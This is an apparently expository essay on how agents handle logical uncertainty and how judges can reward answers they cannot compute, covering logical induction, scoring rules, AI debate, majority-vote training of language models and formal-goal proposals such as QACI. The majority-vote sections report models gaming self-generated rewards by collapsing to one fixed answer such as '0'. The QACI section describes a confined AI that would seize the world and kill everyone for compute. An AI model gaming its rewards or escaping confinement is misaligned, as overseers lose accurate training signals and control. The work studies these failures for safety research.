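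Logical inductors have a similar guarantee, called *unbiasedness from feedback*. It uses the same kind of statements and weighting rules as the theorem on how often a digit occurs, but the statements do not have to be pseudorandom. As before, w_i is the weight of the ith statement, and t_i is 1 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false. If P_i is its price on day i and the answers arrive in time, then

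[w_1 × (P_1 − t_1) + … + w_n × (P_n − t_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n)

approaches zero as n grows. This means that the average price on the weighted days approaches the share of statements that are true.

The timing condition requires the rule to give weight only to test days spaced so that a computer can settle the statement from one test day within a number of steps proportional to the number of the next. If the nth statement takes 10^n steps to settle, the test days could be 2, 100 and 10^100, and the one after that would be a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. These gaps give a trader time to collect its winnings before it bets against a bias again.

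The trader never collects on a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, so the theorem doesn't cover such statements. It does cover statements about the 10^n-th digit of pi, because the axioms settle every digit, but no real agent would reach the third test day. Even with quick answers, an agent couldn't decide between the two payment rules, because a proof about a digit of pi doesn't establish what someone will pay for it.

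### Rewards that take an experiment to see

Sometimes an agent can find out about a reward only with extra effort. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth as much as possible, so it takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is worth more. To learn this, it would have to go out of its way to press the button first. Once an agent knows the best policy, it may do better to stop observing its rewards, because it still receives the ones it does not see.

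*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a more general theory. Many goals concern things that an agent does not directly perceive. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa usually does not see the result.

Kosoy first describes a case in which learning is impossible. An agent chooses between two actions in each round and always sees the same thing. In one world the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and in the other world the rewards are reversed. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected reward is 0.5 a round whatever it does, while an agent that knew its world would get 1. An agent that has computed the next digit of pi but does not know how rewards are assigned has the same problem.

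Replacing the unseen reward with the agent's estimate of it would hide this loss. Both actions would then earn 0.5 in both worlds, so every policy would appear perfect.

Kosoy's solution is to let the reward depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of every observation after every possible sequence of actions and earlier observations. If no experiment can distinguish two situations, they are the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a number to each of these states and must be continuous, so that states which behave almost identically for long enough have almost equal rewards. It must also average correctly. If the agent is in state μ with probability p and in state ν otherwise, then

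R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p × R(μ) + (1 − p) × R(ν).

Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to one that uses an experiment and a scoring rule. The experiment is a policy that stops after a finite time with probability 1 in any environment. The scoring rule assigns a bounded number to each possible record of the experiment, and the average score must equal the reward for the state the agent was in when the experiment began.

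For example, Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to have paperclips inside a closed box. It shapes scrap metal in the box by pulling levers on the outside, and the sounds give it some idea of what is happening. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made. The machine has to open the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, but keep it closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

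The main theorem limits how much an agent loses by having to learn. It covers a simpler situation, like that of a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see which balls are gold but does not know which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh some. *Regret* here is the average reward per round of an agent that knew the environment from the start, minus that of the learning agent. Future rounds count for less by a factor of γ each. As γ approaches 1, the regret is at most about

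C × ∛[(τ + t) × (D_1 + 1) × (D_2 + 1) × (1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ))].

C is a fixed constant, t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, and D_1 and D_2 measure how complicated the possible reward functions are. τ measures how much the agent's starting state can matter in the long run. All of these must be finite for the bound to be useful. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and an agent that sees which state it is in and knows how the reward depends on the environment's behavior. The regret is an average over the agent's prior, so the bound does not guarantee low regret in every environment.

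The part of the formula that depends on γ is about 0.19 when 1 − γ is 0.001, and about 0.024 when it is 0.000001. An agent a thousand times more patient can therefore reduce its loss about eightfold. When rewards are visible, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root, so it shrinks faster. Kosoy's algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs the experiment, and then picks again.

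A finite τ rules out traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from. An agent's own destruction is usually a trap. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body, so the reward depends on a world the robot will never see. Kosoy could allow for such rewards by giving up the guarantee of learning. Alternatively, the agent could rely on an outside adviser who knows which actions are dangerous, but the post does not work out this idea. The post also suggests extending a reward function to unfamiliar states by choosing the shortest program for the experiment and its scoring rule, which would reintroduce the preference for simple rules.

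A distant digit of pi fits Kosoy's definition only trivially, because the digit is the same in every environment and R is therefore a constant. An experiment that stops immediately and scores the correct digit would measure R perfectly, but nobody can write that scoring rule without knowing the digit. The model covers uncertainty about the environment but assumes the mathematical facts are known.

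The digit fits better if the environment includes a computer, as in Kosoy's Turing reinforcement learning, and the reward is whatever a particular program would print. The agent can then do the experiment by running the program, which is reasonable for the trillionth digit. For the 10^100th, t is more than 10^99 steps, so the bound is useless unless 1 − γ is far below 10^−99. A reward for finding a run of 1,000 ones anywhere in pi does not fit this version, because the search might never end. The payment rule fits only if the agent can investigate it, such as by asking the payer about later digits.

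### Goals that depend on an endless future

An agent may know exactly what it is rewarded for and still be unable to learn how to achieve it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing endless sequences of steps. Typical goals are to keep a pole always upright or to have a car eventually reach a destination.

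A goal is learnable if, after a limited number of trial steps, an algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The limit may depend on ε, δ, the goal and the number of states and actions, but not on how the environment works, since the agent does not know that.

In their small example, an agent starts in state g and has two actions. One moves it to state h with probability p, and the other moves it to state q with the same probability. Otherwise it stays in g. It cannot get from q to h, although it can start again during its trials. Its goal is to reach h eventually, but it doesn't know which action leads there. Repeating the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, while repeating the wrong one never does.

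If p is one in a million, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of moving the agent out of g. Until it has seen a move, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues prove that it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 trials when p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because the agent does not know p, no fixed number of trials is enough.

They prove the same is true of every LTL goal except those for which a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has succeeded. They also ran several existing algorithms on the small example, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of trials needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

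A deadline makes the goal learnable. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a wrong guess barely reduces its chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent will soon see a move. Knowing in advance that p is at least, say, 0.01 would also help.

Yang and colleagues (2023) extend the positive result from LTL to objectives in general. Any continuous objective is learnable from a limited number of trials, and any computable objective is learnable with both limited trials and limited computation. The algorithm ignores any part of the history too late to change the value by more than ε/2, and solves the remaining finite problem with a known method. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues conjecture that they cover most, if not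 all, of the learnable objectives that researchers have proposed.

These theorems don't help with the two payment rules, because they assume the agent already has a correct description of its objective. The result about trials also assumes the agent can evaluate the objective without effort, even if this means calculating a distant digit.

The example with two actions has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose an agent must pick one of two programs and gets a reward of 1 if the program it picks ever halts. The agent knows that exactly one of them halts. It can find out which by running both until one halts, but no time limit set in advance is long enough for every such pair.

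### Practising on calculations that finish

An agent can get as many answers as it likes about calculations small enough to run. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest training on these. An agent that can run medium-sized calculations could learn to predict their results from small ones. It could then study many medium-sized calculations and predict the results of large ones it cannot run.

Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in 2019 about how to understand this kind of practice. Demski started from an analogy with prediction. An agent's ultimate goal is reward, but it can learn a lot by predicting what it will see, because it gets far more feedback on its predictions than it gets from rewards. Logic could be a third source of feedback, since an agent can invent puzzles at any time, check its answers, and improve its reasoning before it has to use it. Someone who has just learned the rules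 of chess, for example, can improve by thinking through possible games without playing any.

Kosoy wanted a precise statement of what an agent gains from making up puzzles, preferably a bound on its regret. Some models show how prediction helps an agent earn more reward, but Kosoy knew of none that did the same for logic. Kosoy also doubted that formal logic would lead to a practical method that a simpler approach could not match. The argument for using formal logic is that an agent can run any program for only a limited time, so it may need to prove things about the programs it cannot finish.

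Demski replied that this was not the argument for logic, and that the point was to practise on programs that finish. Kosoy agreed that such practice was useful but thought Turing reinforcement learning could achieve it without formal logic.

Demski and Kosoy still disagreed about what a theory should explain. People can estimate how likely an unproved statement of arithmetic is to be true, and Demski wanted to understand what it means to do this well. Logical induction gives an answer, though Demski conceded that it is far too slow to be how people make these estimates. Kosoy had also learned from logical induction, but thought its important idea was that a hypothesis can describe only part of the world.

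Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about who should choose the exercises. Demski objected to giving the agent a series of problems similar to the one it will face, because choosing them is part of the task and the agent should find the relevant comparisons itself. Kosoy replied that an agent without any training sequence could never discover the rules of chess. Demski agreed that the agent needs enough experience to learn the rules, but thought it should be able to play well without many real games.

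Practice can mislead an agent if large calculations do not behave like small ones. The number of primes up to x is close to the logarithmic integral of x, and is smaller than it for every whole number x ≥ 2 that anyone has checked. An agent that practised on these cases would wrongly expect the pattern to continue. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes overtakes the logarithmic integral infinitely often, and mathematicians now know that this first happens below 1.4 × 10^316.

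In this case a proof refuted a pattern that an agent could not feasibly have learned to doubt through practice, which supports Demski's view that logic has something to add. But a designer may not have to build logic into the agent. Checking a finished proof is a calculation that ends, so an agent like Kosoy's could learn from experience to run a proof checker and trust its results.

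## Paying for answers the judge cannot compute

Practice can make an agent better at mathematics, but the judge who pays for its answers must still decide which ones deserve a reward. Sometimes only the agent can find the answer. For example, an agent with a large server could compute the trillionth binary digit of pi, while a judge with a pocket calculator could not. Neither could compute the 10^100th digit, however large the reward, so the judge can hope only for an honest probability or an admission of ignorance.

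### Proofs and certificates

The judge can pay a fixed sum for an answer that comes with checkable evidence. Finding a factor of a 600-digit number may be beyond any computer, but a judge who receives a factor can check it with one division. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples. A formula for an integral can be hard to find, but a computer can test a proposed formula at a few sample points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds.

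A digit of pi is harder to certify. An agent that has computed the digit can turn its steps into a formal proof, but checking that proof takes about as long as the calculation. The judge needs a faster test, which randomness can provide. Suppose the agent multiplies two square tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and columns. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the judge picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two tables in turn, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the agent's answer. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

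*Interactive proofs* extend this idea to calculations in general. The judge asks a series of random questions, and an agent with a wrong result is unlikely to answer them all consistently. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a method for checking a calculation that takes T steps and S units of memory. The judge's work is proportional to S² times a power of the logarithm of T. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe's method for computing a single digit of pi needs very little memory, so the judge's work would be tiny compared with the calculation, even for the 10^100th digit, though the agent would have to do the calculation first.

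These methods also require an exact definition of every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs can fail if the calculation uses a source whose inner workings are hidden, such as a person's opinion. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-agent interactive proofs to some of these calculations.

A judge who rewards only evidence gives the agent nothing when neither side can find the answer. The agent also gets nothing for a good estimate, or for a true claim that cannot be proved from the chosen axioms.

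### Scoring a probability

To pay for estimates, the judge can ask for a probability and wait for the answer. Suppose the question is whether a certain decimal digit of pi is a 7, and someone else will compute the digit next year. The agent reports a probability q. If o is 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not, the judge pays

1 − (q − o)² dollars.

The squared difference is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If the agent's own probability is p, its expected payment is

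p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and the agent loses nothing from it when q equals p. If the agent thinks a 7 has a 10% chance, it earns the following amounts for its possible reports.

| Report | Payment if the digit is a 7 | Payment if it is not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| 10% | $0.19 | $0.99 | $0.91 |
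| 20% | $0.36 | $0.96 | $0.90 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the agent's own probability is always its single best report. The rule here needs the squaring to be strictly proper. If the judge subtracted the absolute difference between q and o instead, an agent whose own probability is 10% would expect to earn $0.82 by reporting 10% and $0.90 by reporting 0%, so it would exaggerate. In its usual form, Brier's rule gives scores from −2 to 0. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that a judge can shift and rescale these scores into payments that are never negative while keeping the rule strictly proper.

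An agent that cannot compute a given binary digit of pi reports a probability of 50% and gets $0.75, while an agent that computes it gets $1. The judge must therefore make the prize large enough that a quarter of it covers the cost of the computation.

The judge can't score a report if the answer never arrives. Suppose it gives no reward in that case, and that the answer arrives with probability r, regardless of what the answer is. The agent should still report p, but reporting q instead lowers its expected reward by only r × (q − p)². For the 10^100th digit, r is practically zero, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer one report to another. Giving a default reward when no answer arrives doesn't help, because the agent gets the same amount whatever it reports.

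The judge can also encourage false reports if one answer, when correct, is more likely to be found by the deadline than the other. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that someone will prove it by the deadline, and if it is false, there is a 10% chance that someone will refute it. A proof and a refutation then each have a 9% chance of arriving. The agent earns money only in those cases, so its best report is 50%. A search can confirm that the digits of pi contain a run of 1,000 ones but can never refute it, so the best report for that claim is 100%, however unlikely the agent thinks the run is.

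Sometimes the judge can check a sample instead of waiting. Suppose the judge asks what share of the first trillion binary digits of pi are ones. The judge picks one position at random, computes only that digit, and scores the reported share as if it were the probability that the digit is a one. An agent that knows the true share does best by reporting it.

This is a simple *rational proof*, an interactive proof in which the agent receives a payment instead of a pass or fail. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced the idea. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) explains that an honest agent may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. In the example with the digits, an error of 0.001 in the reported share costs the agent one millionth of the prize on average, so counting accurately may not be worth the effort.

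### Splitting a calculation by debate

The judge can also reward two agents for checking each other. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.

Suppose debater A claims that the whole numbers from 1 to 8 add up to 37, debater B disagrees, and the judge can do only one addition. A has to state the running total at the halfway point and gives 10, which is correct. B has done the sum and knows the mistake comes later, so B disputes the second half. A then gives 21 as the total after 6, which is also correct, and B disputes the last two additions. A gives 29 as the total after 7. B disputes the step from 21 to 29, and the judge adds 7 to 21, gets 28 and rules against A.

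If A starts from the right place and ends with a wrong total, at least one step must be wrong. A debater who has done the calculation can always lead the judge to that step. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so 40 rounds are enough for a trillion steps. For a general program, A states the full contents of memory at the halfway point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse debates of this kind about programs that can also ask people questions. They call their approach *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a program that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debater needs time proportional to T × log T and the judge needs time proportional to S × log T. The number of questions the judge must ask people does not grow with T. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

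The judge needs even less time if the debaters can question separate copies of each other that cannot communicate. A then writes out the full record of the calculation, B points to one mistake, and the judge reads only the relevant part. The judge's time is proportional to the length of one question times log T, so it no longer depends on the memory.

People do not always give the same answer to a question, so another theorem treats their answers as random. It requires the program's sensitivity to those answers to be at most K, meaning that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the program's final output changes by at most K × ε. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K². The honest side wins at least three fifths of the time, and the judge can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. If K stays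 constant, a longer calculation requires no more human answers. But K can be as large as T, and then debate saves no human effort.

In one example, A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks several people about that study alone. A wins if close to three quarters of them find a serious flaw.

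In further theorems, A can also propose the solution it defends, for example by supplying a plan and an argument that the plan will work. All the results assume that the debaters can predict human answers accurately and that a person with enough time could check the entire argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Debate does not help with the 10^100th digit of pi. About 330 rounds would reduce the dispute to one term of the sum, but A would have to begin by stating the total of the first half of the terms, which nobody can calculate. If A made up a total, it would almost certainly be wrong, and B could win by disputing either half. A would lose even if it had guessed the right digit, and the judge would not learn what the digit is.

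### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, but N is the product of two 300-digit primes. B can use a fast test to learn that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. A argues that no number from 2 to the square root of N divides it, and splits this range in half. B knows that one half contains a factor, but not which half. To win by guessing, B would have to choose the correct half nearly 1,000 times in a row.

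This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but in other subjects the debaters may have no such test to offer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by requiring A to be able to write out the full argument, which loses much of the advantage of splitting a question into parts.

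In *prover-estimator debate*, a prover splits a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Suppose the prover splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 parts and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator knows that one part does, but not which one, so it gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot find a probability that is wrong in a predictable direction, and it loses.

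But the prover could lose with the same argument if N really were prime. The correct probability for each part would then be 100%. An estimator that said 99.9% would be only slightly wrong about each part, but together those errors would be enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly affect the conclusion. A programmer might achieve this by supplying enough tests that the case for the code does not depend on any single one.

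An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can find a stable way to split the claim into parts it can settle. With comparable computing power, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even without stability. If stability fails, the judge may therefore reject a true claim, but should not usually accept a false one. By July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had corrected an error in the main theorem. Their earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the new one limits the effect of changes in the overall probability of each part.

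### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems with known answers and reward each correct response. If the answers are unknown, they can have the model answer each problem many times and reward every response that matches the most common answer. This method doesn't require a proof, an opponent or an answer that becomes known later, but it rewards agreement even when the most common answer is wrong.

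*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test problems without showing them the answers, using 64 responses to each problem for the vote. The tests included AIME 2024 and AMC, both from American school competitions, and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of varying difficulty. The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
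|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

Mistral-Nemo's result on AIME was one exception to these gains. Another was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. But on every test, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had learned more than just to repeat its old majority answers.

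One reason is that a wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model gives ten wrong responses to a problem, and only two of them agree. Those two wrongly get a reward, but the other eight correctly get nothing. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another reason. Each training step adjusts the whole model using many problems at once, and a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Errors on different problems can therefore cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions. In five models, the expected adjustment from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the margin of error. Reversing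 30% of the correct rewards at random did not change this direction. But when Wilson and colleagues reversed about as many according to response length, the adjustment pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

True answers still worked better than majority rewards over a full training run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority votes on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority rewards did correct some mistakes on problems outside the training set. Of the 66 hardest-level problems that the original model's majority vote got wrong, the majority vote of the model trained with majority rewards got 13 right.

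### Learning to agree on wrong answers

Longer training can undo these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. The model at first improved about as fast with majority rewards as with true answers. After roughly 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests peaked and then collapsed, while its rewards jumped. It had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because all its answers match. A model in *Co-rewarding* (2025) learned to give "0" as its final answer even after correct reasoning.

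He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward based on a model's own responses or confidence. Even with their most stable settings, training on DAPO collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also explain how the vote reinforces itself. If the most common answer has a share p of the responses, and training continues until the model has adapted fully to one round of rewards, the share becomes

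p × c / (p × c + 1 − p),

where c is greater than 1 and depends on how freely the model may change. With c = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each time. But if the same answer keeps winning and each step increases its share, that share approaches 100% whether or not the answer is right.

More votes do not fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra votes make the majority more likely to match the answer the model tends to give, which may be wrong. On a question with two possible answers, if a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 responses is right about 98% of the time, but if the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often.

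If nobody can find the answer, rewarding the majority vote can make a model confident in an answer it has no evidence for. A model that knows nothing about the 10^100th binary digit of pi might answer 0 and 1 equally often, but one of them will win the first vote by chance. The reward then makes that answer more common and more likely to win again. The model could end up giving the same digit every time without having learned anything about pi.

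A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem while three models trained on the test sets themselves. Overall, the models went from failing to solving 0.7% of problems and got worse on 21.6%. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. On the problems it lost or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the final third of training.

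The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on far fewer MATH-500 problems, only 0.8%. Earlier training matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn mathematics and science from imperfect rewards, including rewards based on their own responses, while Llama models mostly could not. A Llama model did much better after extra training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

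### Limiting the damage

Developers can stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to identify a good stopping point. Training also became more stable when they took all the votes from the original model, so that the model being trained could not change the target by changing its answers. Using only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

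He and colleagues found that training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 128 or fewer. When they trained on 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, its accuracy on other tests still improved. They suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general reasoning. But even with a small set, the model can become certain of wrong answers to the training problems.

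An outside check can correct a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking responses with a tool can stop this. He et al. also had models check their own work on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a few sums. The share of correct rewards fell after about 200 training steps, as the model began to exploit its own checks, then recovered to more than half. The model's true success rate rose throughout.

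## Goals defined by a calculation nobody can run

A judge who pays for answers must eventually decide on a payment, even if only by counting votes. Since a utility function doesn't require a payment, a designer could write down a very long calculation that nobody will ever run and give an AI the goal of maximizing its result. The agent's whole goal would then be a logically uncertain variable.

Researchers have proposed such goals because people find their own values hard to describe. Someone who cannot list everything they care about may still be able to define a process that would produce that list, such as centuries of careful thought. Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*.

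### Christiano's definition

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) presents what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that was not obviously terrible. The definition starts with a mathematical model of a person, which *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes as the simplest system that matches detailed data recorded about a real person. It then places this virtual person in an imaginary environment with huge computing power and the ability to make copies of themselves. Whatever the person decides after thinking for as long as they like determines the utility.

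The result, U, is a single number, but the virtual person can make it depend on the agent, for example by simulating universes that contain the agent's program and rating what happens in them. Like U, the output of the agent's program is a logical fact, so the agent can consider how large U would be if it chose each action, as it does in the 5-and-10 problem.

Christiano later described the definition as code that would produce the utility if someone ran it for a very long time. Even finding the model of the person is infeasible. If the shortest matching program had only 1,000 bits, a search would have to cover about 10^301 programs, and a program that behaves like a particular person would surely be much longer.

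An agent doesn't have to run the calculation to pursue U, because some numbers are easy to estimate but impossible to calculate exactly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits, so nobody could write it out, but dividing 2^(2^100) by its natural logarithm gives an estimate that is too low by only about one part in 10^30. Nobody knows a feasible way to tell whether the number is odd or even. U is useful as a goal only if the agent's questions about it are more like estimating the number's size than finding whether it is odd or even.

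Christiano hoped that they would be. People can reason about what the virtual person would probably decide, so an AI as clever as people should manage it too, perhaps by watching real people or asking them. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that the virtual person would rate a plan 1 and a 30% chance that they would rate it 0, while doing nothing is certain to rate 0.6. The agent can first describe the plan to the real person, whose immediate reaction matches the virtual person's verdict 90% of the time. If it goes ahead only when the real person approves, it can expect

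0.7 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.834,

where 0.34 is the probability that the real person objects. Without asking, the best it can expect is 0.7. An observation of the world has improved its guess about a mathematical fact.

Christiano did not think the definition was an adequate way to control an AI, and told readers they would not want to run one with these values. The definition's advantage was that it was precise enough for people to raise precise objections. Christiano also doubted whether an AI would connect the people around it with the virtual person in the calculation. To do so, it would have to assume something about how its surroundings came about, and Christiano was unsure what that assumption should be.

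### QACI

The research organisation Orthogonal calls this general plan *formal-goal alignment*. Designers would first write, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would lead a machine with unlimited computing power to do good things. They would then build an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough. Orthogonal wants to avoid goals that rely on human concepts inside an AI, because those concepts may change as the AI learns.

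Its main candidate for the goal is the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, which Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson have written out formally. Christiano's definition puts a model of a person in an imaginary environment, while QACI leaves the person where they are and changes a file on their computer.

Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large random file, called the question. A person opens it, thinks for perhaps a day, and stores a second file as an answer. The real question is meaningless but is used to mark a place and time, because a long random file is practically certain to be unique.

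The definition then has to specify where that file is in a mathematical model of the world. Leake and Persson consider every universe that a quantum computer could produce from some starting state, and give more weight to simpler starting states. Within each universe they look for pairs of programs, one that splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and one that puts the two back together. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. Two more files, one from before the question existed and one from after, help identify the right universe. They might include the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and an explanation of the plan.

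Once a pair of programs has found the question, the second program can replace it with a different file of the same length. The new file might read "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros. The definition gives more weight to altered worlds that share more of their past with the original, so that as little as possible changes apart from the file.

The definition then calls for running the altered world forward and searching its future for the person's answer. A decoding program might make up an answer instead of reading one. To prevent this, a genuine answer must carry a signature that people can compute with their own equipment but that takes longer to compute than a decoding program is allowed to run. The AI must also be unable to compute it. Leake and Persson suggest a signature that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones.

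The answer is a piece of mathematics that assigns a score to each action the AI could take. It can also contain another query, so a person who needs more than a day can write notes for a fresh copy of themselves, who reads them as a new question and starts the same day again. A thousand years of thought would take about 365,000 such queries. None of these days would happen, so the person need not worry that someone else will build a dangerous AI in the meantime.

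Finally, the AI chooses the action with the highest estimated score and halts. In a companion piece written as a dialogue, Leake suggests that the action could be a single Linux command, which he expects would build and launch a better AI. The first AI would need very strict confinement. Its only goal is to guess well, so if it could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. Minsky and Bostrom worried about the same behavior in a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the designers here accept it as a property of their own system.

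### Which part of the uncertainty is logical

Let h stand for a hypothesis about which universe is real and where in it the files are. Let P(h) be its weight and S_h(a) the score that the person's answer gives to action a if h is true. In simplified form, the AI tries to maximise

S(a) = the sum over all h of P(h) × S_h(a).

The weights P(h) represent empirical uncertainty, including uncertainty about the AI's own location. Leake leaves logical facts out of the hypotheses, so the AI must handle logical uncertainty itself. It does not know S_h(a) even for a single h, because computing it would require simulating a person in a whole universe.

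Suppose there are two hypotheses, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The AI estimates that action a would score 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second, and that action b would score 0.7 and 0.8. If it considered only the more likely hypothesis, it would choose a. When it averages over both, a scores 0.54 and b scores 0.74, so it chooses b. This is why Leake wants the AI to take the average instead of first settling on its best guess about the person.

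The definition fixes both the weights and the scores, so once the files exist, S(a) is one definite number for each action. All the AI's remaining uncertainty about S(a) is logical, because the sum already accounts for uncertainty about which universe is real.

### Goals about which calculations run

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a more general account of goals that the agent cannot observe. The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on which calculations the universe runs and on their results.

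*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains what it means for the universe to run a calculation. The definition starts with a list of every possible set of results for the calculations of interest. For a single binary digit of pi, the list has two entries, 0 and 1. The universe has run the calculation if its physical history is consistent with only one entry, for example because somebody computes the digit and writes down a 1. If nothing that ever happens depends on the digit, the history is consistent with both entries, and the universe has not run the calculation.

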